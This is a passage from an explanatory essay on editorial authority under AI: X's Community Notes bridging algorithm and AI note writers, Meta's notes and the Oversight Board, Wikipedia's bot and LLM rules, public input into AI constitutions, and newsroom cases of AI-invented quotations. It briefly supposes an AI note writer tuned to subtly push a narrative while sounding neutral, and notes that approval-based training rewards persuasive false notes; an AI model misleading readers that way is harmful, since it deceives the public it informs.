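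No contributor can publish a note alone, and X's staff don't approve notes one by one. But X wrote the algorithm that determines which notes appear, and it does more than count votes.

### How the algorithm picks a note

Under majority rule, the larger political side could publish whatever it liked. X's algorithm instead looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful, an approach known as bridging. It treats a rating of "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$:

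$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean. The rater intercept $i_u$ measures how generous the rater is, and the note intercept $i_n$ measures how helpful people find the note after accounting for the other terms. The two factors, $f_u$ and $f_n$, place the rater and the note on a single line of disagreement. If the factors have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating. Nobody specifies in advance what the line represents. The software finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings contributors have given.

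X's documentation gives an intercept of 0.40 as the basic threshold for showing a note, although the published code varies it in some cases. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.2 and 100 equally generous people rate two notes. Eighty of them have a factor of +1 and twenty have a factor of −1.

| | "Helpful" among the 80 | "Helpful" among the 20 | Total | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
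| Note B | 56 | 14 | 70 | 0 | 0.5 |

For note A, the model has to predict 1 for the larger group and 0 for the smaller one. The midpoint of those predictions is 0.5, and subtracting the mean of 0.2 leaves an intercept of 0.3, so the note stays hidden. In each group, 70% of people found note B helpful, which gives it an intercept of 0.5, and X shows it even though it got ten fewer helpful ratings than note A. The real model also penalises large values, and it penalises intercepts five times as heavily as factors, so it tends to attribute a rating to viewpoint when viewpoint could explain it.

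The same arithmetic shows how raters can remove a note. If thirty more people from the smaller group rate note B unhelpful, that group's approval falls from 70% to 28%, the intercept falls to 0.29 and the note disappears. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a particular note "not helpful". The note had earned helpful status in about three hours and lost it after about a day. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the loss, but the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, found at least twenty similar appeals from this channel and another.

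Agreement across a divide is also slow and rare. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* cites a study of X from 2021 to early 2025 in which only 8.3% of proposed notes reached the public, after an average delay of 26 hours. Another 87.7% never received enough ratings, or enough agreement, for a verdict. One study found that reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% after a note appeared, but most of the audience may have already seen the post by then.

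### AI writers and human raters

X responded to the shortage of timely notes by letting software write them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), which members of X's Community Notes team wrote with academics, proposed that both people and LLMs write notes but only people rate them. The ratings would also help train the LLMs. X announced a pilot in July 2025 under the slogan "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge", as The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025) reported. X admitted the first AI writer that September.

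Anyone can build an AI writer for Community Notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, explain that a new one must first pass automatic checks on 50 notes for working links, abusive language and likely helpfulness. Its daily limit then depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes that contributors judged helpful minus the number they judged unhelpful, as a percentage of all its notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Human writers would score about 1.4% on notes that drew enough ratings, so an AI writer has to do much better than the average human writer to write notes on a large scale.

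Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes for SpaceXAI, X's owner, and built the largest AI writer, the Community Writer. It runs on versions of Grok and uses the same public interface as outside developers' systems. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that earned helpful status, and it accounted for 55% of those helpful notes' views. Its notes received only 22% of contributors' ratings. On posts where it and somebody else both proposed notes, it proposed first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted.

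Miller and colleagues call this output additive. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had no human proposal. They infer that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another, but people may never have looked at those posts, or may write less now that software usually writes a note first. The number of helpful notes a day rose by 86% between September 2025, just before the first AI writer arrived, and September 2026. If the Community Writer still had its June share at the end of that period, all other writers together were producing about 89 helpful notes for every 100 that people produced in September 2025. People are therefore probably writing fewer helpful notes than before, though contributors may have been leaving for other reasons.

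People still have the formal right to decide which notes appear, but much of the selection happens before they see anything. The Community Writer's figures for its largest source of posts show this over four weeks in June.

| Stage | Who or what selects | Posts remaining |
|---|---|---|
| A post enters the feed | Users, for example by asking Grok whether it is true | 682,889 |
| A note seems likely to succeed | A predictive model | 116,649 |
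| The writer produces a draft | LLMs, which may decline | 76,787 |
| A draft passes the filters | More models | 8,981 |
| A note earns helpful status | Human raters | 946 |

The raters have a veto, since no note appears unless enough of them find it helpful. But they can't rescue a good draft that the filters rejected, and they didn't turn down every note that failed at the last stage. Some notes received too few ratings for a verdict. Others were withdrawn by another model, which uses early ratings to delete notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three people have voted and before the notes reach many more raters.

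X has a good reason for this, because the raters are volunteers with limited time. A note generally needs at least ten ratings to earn helpful status, and 54% of the undecided notes in June had fewer. A single AI writer posting its maximum of 500 notes a day would need at least 5,000 ratings a day for every note to have a chance at that status. According to Miller and colleagues, 29% of ratings on the Community Writer's notes go to notes that succeed, compared with 17% for the best human writers' notes.

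If the raters seldom open the sources, I would be more worried about persuasion than volume. These figures don't show how often the raters open them.

 

X trained the AI writer and several of its filters on notes that contributors had liked in the past. Contributors who don't check a note can rate a plausible false one as highly as a true one, so this training rewards convincing prose as well as accuracy. One filter compares screenshots of the cited sources with the post, which should catch some errors. But all the published measures of success are based on approval. Allen and colleagues found in 2024 that 97% of a sample of human-written notes on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Expert checks on a random sample of recent AI notes would show whether they are as accurate.

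*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested a different AI writer, with less favorable results. Only 13.07% of the LLM's notes earned helpful status, compared with 18.02% of human notes, and the successful ones took a median of 7.38 hours, compared with 5.90 for human notes. But contributors judged only 1.12% of the LLM's notes unhelpful, compared with 4.13% of human notes. The LLM also had a higher success rate than 84.7% of individual human writers. The human average was still higher because a few prolific people write many of the successful notes.

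The LLM in that test tended to submit its notes later, so they collected fewer ratings. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* argues that the share of notes that X displays reflects both the quality of the notes and the number of people available to rate them. A good note that only six people see will fail, and it will count the same in the totals as a mediocre note that divided fifty people.

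Since February 2026, writing and rating notes have also become harder to tell apart. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines X's Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note on a flagged post, then revises it in response to contributors' ratings and written suggestions. A contributor who suggests a better source helps write the note, but Grok determines how the suggestion is used.

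### Meta's version and the Oversight Board

Meta built its own Community Notes on X's open-source algorithm and replaced professional fact-checkers with them in the United States in 2025. It told the Oversight Board that it doesn't plan to admit AI writers. Contributors may use AI, but a person must submit the note and counts as its author.

Before expanding its notes programme abroad, Meta asked the Board which countries to leave out. The Board had little data from Meta and relied mostly on research about X, so its March 2026 opinion is better evidence about the design than about how well Meta's version works. The Board doubted that notes could be Meta's main defence against misinformation that doesn't meet the threshold for removal, because they arrive late and there are too few of them. For example, during the 2024 riots that followed the Southport stabbings in Britain, five prominent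 accounts that spread false claims on X published 1,060 posts, one of which received a note.

Meta has reported that only about 6% of proposed notes appear. Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, reports that Meta published 900 notes in the first six months in the United States, while it put fact-checking labels on some 35 million Facebook posts in the EU over a similar period. That comparison exaggerates the gap in human work, since Meta's software copies one fact-checker's verdict onto many matching posts. But the number of labelled posts is what matters to a user who comes across a false claim.

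One of the Board's objections concerns the algorithm's reliance on a single line of disagreement. An expert told the Board that a country might have a clear liberal–conservative divide while its contributors rate notes according to whether they like a certain football star. The algorithm would then bridge the football divide instead of the political one. A worse case is two large groups that disagree about most things but share a prejudice against a third. Suppose, with the same mean of 0.2 as before, that 45 raters sit at each end of the line and 10 members of a minority sit in the middle. A note insulting the minority is rated helpful by 80% of each large group and by none of the ten. Its intercept is 0.52, which is high enough for the note to appear.

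Adding a second line, with the minority at one end and everyone else at the other, would cut that intercept to 0.2 and keep the note hidden. Experts told the Board that such a design is technically possible. Someone would still have to decide how many divisions the model should account for. Each extra division makes agreement harder to reach, so fewer notes of any kind would appear.

The Board advised Meta to keep notes out of countries in crisis or protracted conflict. It also wanted Meta to leave repressive countries out of the initial rollout until the company could show that it protects contributors' identities. Countries with a history of large disinformation networks should be omitted too, it said. It also warned that someone could tune an AI writer to subtly favour a narrative while sounding neutral.

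In June, Meta's *Community Notes PAO* classed the recommendation as "implementing in part". The company promised to consider the Board's criteria and report on its progress, but did not commit to a list of excluded countries. By September it had begun tests in 16 Latin American countries, according to Meta's *Community Notes*. These include Nicaragua and Venezuela, a choice that is hard to reconcile with the advice on repressive states. Meta isn't publishing notes there yet, and says it will only do so once it is confident that the product works well. This delay addresses the risk of bad notes, but the danger to contributors begins earlier, when they sign up and start rating.

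Meta says that the community, not the company, decides what contributors write and rate. This is true of individual notes, but Meta also told the Board that it uses a classifier to make some posts less prominent in the list where contributors look for posts that need notes. These posts probably break Meta's rules and are awaiting review. Some of the posts most in need of a note may therefore be the hardest for contributors to find.

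### Wikipedia's volunteers and their bots

Wikipedia's volunteers have more control over their software. Anyone who wants to run a bot that edits English Wikipedia automatically has to describe the task in public and apply to the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers. The group usually orders a short trial, and anybody can inspect the edits and object. Approval covers only the task described. The operator has to answer complaints and repair damage. If a bot causes problems, an administrator can block it without asking the operator first.

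The volunteers who run ClueBot NG, a bot that reverts vandalism on Wikipedia, choose the largest share of good edits that it may wrongly flag, and the software calculates the matching threshold. According to the bot's documentation, it caught about 55% of vandalism with a limit of 0.25%, and catches about 40% with the stricter limit of 0.1% that replaced it.

On a hypothetical day with 100,000 good edits and 5,000 acts of vandalism, the looser limit would revert 2,750 acts of vandalism and 250 good edits. The stricter one would revert 2,000 and 100. By choosing the stricter limit, the operators gave up 750 correct reverts to avoid 150 wrongful ones, and left the remaining vandalism to human patrollers. Social media companies make the same kind of choice when they set a threshold, but their users seldom learn what it is.

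English Wikipedia's editors have been stricter about text from LLMs. In August 2025 they allowed administrators to delete a page without the usual week of discussion if it showed clear signs that an LLM had written it and nobody had checked it, such as invented references or a sentence addressed to the person who typed the prompt. In March 2026 they prohibited the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still use an LLM for basic corrections to their own writing or for help translating an article, provided they check the result. Other language editions make their own rules.

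A ban like this is hard to enforce, because some people naturally write like an LLM and a careful editor can disguise generated text. It does establish that the editor who saves a sentence is responsible for it, whatever software she used.

The volunteers' influence extends to the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the servers. In June 2025 the Foundation paused a planned test of AI-written summaries at the top of articles after editors protested. It had the formal authority to continue, but it depends on those editors to write and maintain the encyclopedia. Facebook's users have no comparable influence over Meta, which is one reason Wikipedia's arrangements would be difficult to copy. The arrangements also depend on volunteers who understand both the rules and the tools. Neumann and colleagues warn that a community which leaves enforcement to a prompted LLM may lose that expertise and rewrite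 its rules to suit the model.

### Can the public write the rules?

Contributors to Community Notes apply rules that X wrote, and people who choose their own feeds set rules only for themselves. A few companies and public bodies have asked larger groups what rules should apply to everyone.

From 2009, Facebook let users vote on changes to its governing documents, but the result was binding only if at least 30% of active users took part, a condition that was almost impossible to meet. In November 2012, Facebook proposed to abolish the system. About 669,000 people voted on the proposal that December, and 88% of them opposed it. Because Facebook had a billion users, a binding result required some 300 million participants, and the company abolished the system despite the vote.

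Later exercises have mostly used smaller groups that reflect the population and have time to learn about the subject. In 2024 the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, brought together a citizens' council of 120 people to discuss how Germany should deal with disinformation, alongside a much larger online consultation. The council gave the interior minister its recommendations, which were not binding on the government or any platform.

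Meta has run "community forums" with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The first large one, in 2022, asked about 6,000 people from 32 countries how to handle bullying and harassment in virtual reality. Another, in 2023, asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how AI chatbots should behave. Participants read briefing materials, discussed them in small groups, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after. In the 2023 forum, most thought it acceptable for a chatbot to seem human, or to draw on a user's earlier conversations, as long as the user knew.

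This method can show what people think after some reflection, which an ordinary poll can't. But Meta chose the topics and kept the right to ignore the answers. It is also hard to trace any particular rule to the forums, because a company that already favoured human-like chatbots with memory would have built them anyway. A better test of influence would be a forum whose participants rejected something Meta wanted to do.

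The experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, went further because its organisers used the public's answers to build a working model. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles, called a constitution. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for an AI system and vote on one another's proposals. They used Polis, an online tool that groups participants by how they vote. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

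The organisers kept statements with support across the groups, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions for training. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. It put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's constitution and a comparable one on its own. The two performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's version showed less social bias on a standard test.

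The experiment is good evidence that a company can train a usable model on principles that outsiders wrote, but weaker evidence that the public can govern a model, because the organisers decided whom to ask, which statements to leave out, how much agreement was enough and how to word the final text. Like Community Notes, the method gives the least guidance on the questions that divide people most. Participants disagreed, for example, on whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so the public constitution did not include a position on it. When a user asks about such a conflict, the model's answer therefore depends on the rest of its training, which the company controls.

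Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution for its products. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. Its staff wrote, with comments from outside experts, the much longer constitution that it published in January 2026.

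## Who makes editorial decisions in newsrooms that use AI

English Wikipedia holds editors responsible for every sentence they save, whatever software they use. Newspapers that use LLMs have mostly kept a similar, older arrangement, in which the reporter answers to an editor and the editor answers to the public. But LLMs may now produce a growing part of a story before either of them makes any decisions about it.

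### From lead to correction

The Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, surveyed 1,004 journalists in late 2024 for *AI Adoption by UK Journalists*. Of these, 56% used AI for work at least once a week, and 16% had never used it. They mostly used it to process existing material: 49% used it at least monthly for transcription or captions, 33% for translation and 30% for grammar and copy-editing. Fewer used it for story research (22%), ideas (16%), headlines and other parts of articles (16%) or checking facts and sources (12%). One in ten generated first drafts, according to the publishers' association Digital Content Next.

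Surveys from 2026 give higher figures, though they come from companies that sell services to public relations firms. Muck Rack (2026) found that 82% of 897 journalists, mostly in the United States, used at least one AI tool. Cision surveyed nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets and found that the share using no AI tools had fallen from 33% to 21% in a year. Their most common use was brainstorming angles and interview questions (48%). Abramo (2026), in *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches*, finds it reassuring that the story itself "remains firmly in human hands". This seems too optimistic, because the angle and the questions determine much of what a story says. An editor reading the finished draft also can't tell which angles or questions came from AI.

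The Plain Dealer in Cleveland uses AI from the beginning of a story. According to Večernji list's *Gdje je granica između novinara i 'AI farmera sadržaja'?*, the newspaper's software transcribes local government meetings and searches official websites for story ideas. A reporter still has to pursue a lead, but chooses from those the software found. Other tools help with drafts, correct spelling and suggest headlines. Chris Quinn, the editor, says that relieving his reporters of writing freed up a working day for them each week. His newsroom had about 400 staff in the late 1990s and has 71 now. Lionel Barber, a former editor of the Financial Times, called Quinn's view completely stupid.

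The Danish newspaper Berlingske sets a different limit. Its editor, Tom Jensen, says the paper doesn't let AI write articles and requires a journalist to rework whatever its AI tools produce. Both editors would probably say that people make the decisions. But a reporter who receives a draft judges whether it is acceptable, rather than deciding what it says as its writer would.

At the news agency Reuters, an LLM has picked the best parts of a video to make a rough edit, which people then refine. Dow Jones, the publisher of the Wall Street Journal, uses an LLM to translate articles into Korean, Japanese, German, French and Arabic, and values getting translations sooner. Digiday's *Publishers apply AI to streamline tasks and improve audience experience* describes both uses. In each case, the person in charge may not know enough to review the result properly. An editor who hasn't watched all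 the footage won't know which shots the model left out, and one who doesn't read Korean can't judge a Korean translation, even though she has the authority to stop it.

Someone senior used to look at a story one last time when deciding where to place it on the page. On many news sites, a recommender system now orders most of the page, sometimes using grades that editors give to stories. The American political news site Politico went further in 2024. Someone there chose to put AI summaries of live events near the top of the home page, but no one edited or approved the text before it appeared.

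Corrections depend on people noticing mistakes, and copies make mistakes harder to correct. The Norwegian site Nettavisen removed an invented quotation in May 2026, but several newspapers with the same owner published the quotation afterwards.

### When editors wrote the rules

Newsrooms automated writing long before LLMs. In 2014 the Associated Press began using software to write company earnings reports, and went from about 300 a quarter to more than 3,000. Such programs put figures into sentences that people have written. For example, a program might write that profit "jumped" if it grew by more than 10% and "rose" if it grew by less. If a company's profit went from $40 million to $45 million (12.5%), the program would write "jumped". An editor who found this too excitable could raise the threshold to 15% and know exactly which stories would change.

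An LLM with the same figures might write that profit "surged on strong demand", even though nobody gave it any information about demand. The editor can tell it not to explain the figures, and it will probably comply most of the time, but she can't predict which sentences it will produce.

Templates fail too, usually because of bad data or a case that nobody foresaw. In 2017 the Los Angeles Times reported an earthquake from 1925 as new after the US Geological Survey sent a mistaken alert. The newspaper group Gannett paused its automated sports reports in 2023 after errors that included a placeholder where a team's nickname should have been. Any reader could see these errors, and an engineer could find the line of code responsible, but an invented quotation is harder to spot because it looks just like a real one.

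An editor using templates could make most of her decisions once, when she approved the rules, but with an LLM she has to judge each text or accept that nobody has judged it.

### The inward movement of authority

Sorrentino and colleagues argue that journalists are gradually handing editorial judgment to the AI model. They call this an internal migration and think it happens without any policy that grants the model authority. In their account, the journalist turns from an author into a validator who checks and selects the model's output. Their review proposes six mechanisms for this shift, but it contains no new data, and some of the mechanisms are better supported than others.

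| Mechanism | What it could look like at a reporter's desk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | She trusts a summary and doesn't open the report | Good in other fields; in newsrooms, mostly individual cases |
| Treating the tool as a colleague | Fluent, polite answers feel like a colleague's advice | Research shows that people apply social rules to computers; the effect on news judgment is an inference |
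| House style | The draft sounds like her newspaper | Models can clearly copy a style; whether this makes reporters check less is uncertain |
| Projected values | She assumes that a draft in house style also meets the paper's standards | Mainly argument |
| Place in the workflow | She starts from the machine's draft or list of angles | Moderate: experts, including journalists, had fewer new ideas when they began with suggestions |
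| Opacity and reassuring explanations | The tool explains that its choice of sources "ensures balance" | Experiments elsewhere link explanations to over-reliance; little comes from newsrooms |

House style probably deserves more research than it has had. Copy in a newspaper's house style has usually been through an editor, so a reporter who treats polish as a sign of checking is following a rule that used to work. But an LLM can produce polished copy that no one has checked.

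Workflow may be the mechanism that matters most in daily practice, because it can lead journalists to accept a machine's output even when they know it is flawed. Sorrentino and colleagues note that rejecting or heavily revising a generated text often takes more effort than writing one from scratch. A reporter with twenty minutes until deadline may therefore keep a draft despite knowing that its emphasis is wrong. Sorrentino and colleagues also cite studies of journalists who adapted their work to suit an algorithm they knew was unreliable.

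Peter Vandermeersch's case shows automation bias in an experienced editor. He had edited two leading newspapers and run the Irish arm of the publisher Mediahuis, and was writing about journalism in the age of AI as the group's fellow. The Irish Times' *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist after admission of using AI material* (2026) reports that the Dutch newspaper NRC checked his 53 blog posts. Fifteen contained quotations that were not in the publications he cited, and seven people confirmed that they had never made the statements attributed to them. Vandermeersch said he had summarised reports with AI tools and "worked from those summaries, trusting they were accurate". He stopped applying his own judgment well before the drafting stage, at the point where most journalists in the surveys use AI.

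Interviews are more reassuring. *On Controlled Change* (2025) reports that journalists in Dutch newsrooms were testing AI on routine tasks, were surprised by its speed and saw it as a tool that couldn't replace their judgment. They may be right about their own work, but someone who defers to the software without noticing will also call it a tool, so interviews are poorly suited to detecting such deference.

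In some newsrooms, management decided to delegate work to AI. The Plain Dealer's editor openly took writing away from reporters, and Politico's managers launched tools that bypassed editors. Research on the psychology of individual reporters would not explain these decisions. The claim that nobody decides to delegate is true of other cases, such as that of Vandermeersch, whose employer had rules requiring human oversight.

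### Two television journalists and six videos

Few studies have directly observed journalists working with AI drafts. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes a study in which two American television journalists each made three short news videos with an AI tool over four weeks. It followed an earlier study with student journalists. The two journalists chose to use the tool for the framing and script of every video. They reported that about half of the scripts it wrote needed changes because they were unclear, wrong or clumsy.

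The researchers listed 14 problems in the six videos and attributed nine of them to the AI, including four of the six major ones. Two videos had unnecessary dialogue, one had too few facts and one was too long. The journalists were free to change all of this, but they had found framing and scriptwriting for this format hard to start and very different from their training. They therefore relied on the tool most for the tasks where they were least able to judge its output.

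Six videos are too few to estimate a general error rate, and because no group worked without AI, it is impossible to tell whether the AI made the videos worse. The journalists might have produced more problems alone, or no videos at all. Researchers could learn more by putting known errors into AI drafts, giving the drafts to reporters under a normal deadline and counting how many errors remain. Some of the reporters should have done the interviews themselves and others should not, since a reporter who was in the room is much more likely to notice a sentence that nobody said.

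### The outward movement, to suppliers

Sorrentino and colleagues describe a second shift of control, from news organisations to the companies that supply their AI tools. Publishers already depended on technology platforms for readers and advertising. They now also depend on some of the same companies for tools to produce stories, which makes those companies harder to challenge. Few organisations can afford to build the most capable models. Small newsrooms have the least choice because they lack the money to build an alternative and the size to negotiate.

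An AI supplier can influence the news without intending to. Suppose a newspaper uses an LLM to suggest headlines, and the supplier replaces the model with a version that is more careful about accusing people. Headlines about a mayor's expenses become a little milder. The newspaper's instructions haven't changed and an editor still approves each headline, but she would have to compare months of headlines to see the change.

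Strong evidence from before LLMs shows that publishers depend on platforms to distribute their work. The evidence that a model's supplier has changed what newspapers print is much weaker, and the example above is invented. Sorrentino and colleagues also warn that when publishers use these tools, they produce data that the platforms use to improve their own models and compete with publishers. This depends on the contract, since many business agreements rule out training on a customer's material.

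Authority also moves from the newsroom to managers and technical staff in the same company. According to Sorrentino and colleagues, journalists often leave responsibility for AI to technical or legal teams, and staff without technical training may be unable to contest what a system does. Mayhew (2026) reports in *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds* that a survey by the consultancy FT Strategies and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA found journalists resisting AI. The article treats their reluctance as an obstacle, but reporters who had no part in choosing a tool and can't challenge how it works may simply be cautious.

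### The summer supplement that nobody edited

On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times distributed "Heat Index", a 64-page summer guide with a list of recommended novels, more than half of which didn't exist. One was "Nightshade Market", supposedly by Min Jin Lee, a real novelist who said she had not written it and would not be writing it. The Philadelphia Inquirer had carried the supplement three days earlier.

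Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, reports that the freelance writer Marco Buscaglia used AI for research and didn't check the results. He was working for King Features, which sells comics, columns and supplements to newspapers. King Features had a strict policy against creating material with AI, but it wasn't clear who there was responsible for editing his work. Nobody at the Chicago Sun-Times read the supplement containing his list. A spokesman for the paper's owner told 404 Media (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*) that the paper had never reviewed supplements from King Features because it assumed a newspaper publisher would have edited them.

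Buscaglia, an editor at King Features or anyone at either newspaper could have stopped the list by checking it against a library catalogue for a few minutes, without understanding AI. The Sun-Times had handed this decision to a supplier years before, and the Inquirer had bought material from King Features for over forty years, so the papers' reliance on outside suppliers was much older than the software. AI made it easy to fill a page with plausible errors, and the errors were published because people kept to the old habit of not reading what suppliers sent.

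The Sun-Times first said that its newsroom had neither created nor approved the list, according to Mediaite's *Chicago Sun-Times Apologizes to Readers for AI-Created Summer Reading List*. This didn't satisfy readers, because the paper's name was on what they had bought. Melissa Bell, chief executive of the paper's owner, then called the errors and the failure to tell readers where the section came from unacceptable. Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List* adds that subscribers weren't charged for the edition. The owner promised to review such material in future. King Features fired Buscaglia, who accepted full blame. He faced the harshest consequences, although he was the only person involved without an organisation that could have given him an editor.

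### Politico's two tools

The PEN Guild, the union for Politico's journalists, negotiated a contract that required 60 days' notice and bargaining before the company introduced AI that would substantially affect their jobs. The contract also required AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight. The union's accounts, NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) and *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*, describe two AI products that an arbitrator found to violate this agreement.

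Politico used AI to produce live summaries during the Democratic convention in August 2024 and the vice-presidential debate that October. The summaries appeared outside the normal publishing system and contained factual errors that went uncorrected. Another AI tool, Capitol AI Report-Builder, wrote 500-word reports for paying subscribers, with headlines and citations to Politico journalists' articles. No editor reviewed these reports, and an arbitrator found "glaring errors" in them.

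The journalists whose work the reports cited had no chance to stop them, because the reports never went to an editor. Managers could have stopped both products at any time. The union first complained in August 2024, so Politico apparently ran the summaries of the October debate after learning of the objection. The ruling came on 26 November 2025, about fifteen months after the first complaint. In 2026 Politico agreed to close the Report-Builder and not to revive the summaries.

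The arbitrator in the Politico case wrote that AI "as used in these instances" could not rival human accuracy. He was judging tools that ran without an editor, so the case doesn't establish how well AI performs with one. It shows that a contract can give journalists authority that an ethics code alone would not. Politico already had accuracy standards, but the union needed an enforceable right to notice and oversight to make the company apply them to software. The remedy covered employees and gave nothing to readers who had believed a false summary on the night of the debate.

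### A quotation about ketchup

In May 2026 Nettavisen published an article on new EU rules for disposable plastic. It falsely attributed a quotation about plastic ketchup sachets to Anja Bakken Riise, former head of a Norwegian environmental organisation. When the organisation objected, the reporter confirmed that the quotation was an "AI mishmash" (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026, *Nettavisen felt i PFU for KI-generert sitat*).

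Nettavisen admitted that it hadn't checked its source properly and pointed out that it had removed the quotation the same day. Norway's press council ruled against the publication on 28 October. The council held that the same press ethics apply to content produced by people and by AI, and that the mistake was too serious for a quick correction to make up for it. The reporter could have prevented the mistake with a phone call, but the publication had to answer for it under the existing rule on responsibility, which needed no amendment.

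It worked less well for the copies. The council criticised how they had been followed up, but it couldn't hold Nettavisen responsible for the other newspapers that ran the quotation after the correction, because each editor is responsible for correcting her own publication. A publishing group that shares articles automatically could also share corrections automatically. Otherwise, several editors may each be formally responsible for an error they don't know about.

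### What approval involves at volume

Nearly all the organisations in these cases already had a rule against what happened. Berlingske required a journalist to rework AI output, but in the same month as the Nettavisen case it found invented quotations, paragraphs and people in an article about drinking water. An employee had used an internal AI tool against the rules, according to Aarli-Grøndalen (2026), in *Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater*. A reporter at another newspaper, Information, couldn't find two of the three experts quoted in the drinking water article, and the third had never spoken to Berlingske. Berlingske sent the employee home and hired an outside consultant to review their other articles.

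Outsiders also found the mistakes at Nettavisen and the Sun-Times, and editors at the Sunday Independent and Belfast Telegraph had published some of Vandermeersch's pieces before another newspaper exposed him. These cases suggest that ordinary editing is a weak check on invented quotations. An editor who reads for sense, law and style can approve an invented quotation without being careless in the usual ways, because it makes sense and is well written. This doesn't prove that approval seldom works, since invented quotations that an editor catches before publication never become scandals. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) mentions that commissioning editors have caught some fake AI "journalists" in time.

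Checking a story properly means opening the source or calling the person, which takes time. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) describes a business news site where a single reporter, apparently with heavy use of AI, publishes more than 50 stories a day. In a seven-hour day, that leaves about eight minutes to write and check each one. If a full check took twenty minutes, someone who did nothing else could check only 21 of the 50 stories. If 2% of drafts contained an invented quotation, about three of these drafts would be published unchecked in a five-day week, even if every check were perfect. With the same software but only ten stories a day, the reporter could check every story in under three and a half hours, and perfect checks would catch all the invented quotations.

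A rule that a person must approve everything would treat the two newsrooms alike. Limiting the number of stories per editor, or specifying what approval has to include, would be more useful. A newsroom could, for instance, require a link or recording for each quotation. Software can then search the source for the exact words, which would have exposed the quotations that Vandermeersch took from AI summaries. This check wouldn't catch a fictitious interview, so an editor would still have to ask for notes. Publishers have another reason to define approval precisely, because the EU's AI Act exempts some AI-written text from labelling if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

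Some editors object to AI-written articles for reasons other than inaccuracy. Stephan-Andreas Casdorff, a former publisher of the Berlin newspaper Tagesspiegel, generated several opinion pieces with AI without disclosing it, and the paper stopped publishing him. The paper's editor-in-chief says in Deutschlandfunk's *KI-Skandal* (2026) that the person whose name appears above an article must really be in it. Approving an AI-written text can't meet that standard, because even if Casdorff had checked every fact and agreed with every sentence, readers would still have been wrong about whose argument they were reading.

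### Giving journalists a part in the design

If authority moves from journalists to an AI tool, they might recover some by helping to build it. Sorrentino and colleagues set out four levels of participation: being consulted, being included, collaborating and owning. They point out that letting journalists approve or edit a model's output returns little authority, because it leaves them as validators. Journalists have more influence if they help choose the training data, the prompts and the tests that a tool must pass. In one proposal they discuss, a newsroom's chatbot would route factual and subjective questions differently. Journalists would make the editorial decision about where to draw the line between the two, in advance and on the record.

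A newsroom can rewrite its prompt for headlines but can hardly change a commercial model made for everyone, a limit that Suresh and colleagues call a participatory ceiling. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose a Newsroom Tooling Alliance, in which news organisations would negotiate jointly with suppliers over how the suppliers use data and what their tools do. This would address small newsrooms' weakness in dealing with suppliers better than a workshop in any one newsroom could, but it would require competitors to agree on what they want.

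Journalists still rarely have a structured role in developing AI tools, and Sorrentino and colleagues describe such participation as largely exploratory. It takes time that employers seldom pay for, and technical staff have often decided what problem the tool should solve before journalists join. Journalists then influence how the company introduces a tool but have no say over whether it does. If they later complain, the company can also point to their involvement.

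Politico's collectively bargained contract is the strongest evidence so far that journalists can regain authority over a tool. The journalists didn't help design either product, but the contract gave them a right that the company eventually had to respect, and both products are gone. A design group without such a right may still improve a tool, since reporters know which errors are likely and which would be embarrassing. The first test of its authority will come when its members advise against a tool that management wants.

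## AI assistants and search summaries as editors of the news

Politico's journalists could stop two AI tools because they had a contract with the company that ran the tools, but they have none with Google, OpenAI or Apple, whose software also rewrites news. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT answers questions about the news in newly written text, often after searching the web. A search summary, such as Google's AI Overview, does much the same at the top of the search results. Both rewrite the news after the publisher's editors have finished with it.

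### From a question to an answer

An assistant usually answers a news question by retrieving pages, selecting and condensing passages from them, and linking to some of the sources, but it can also refuse to answer.

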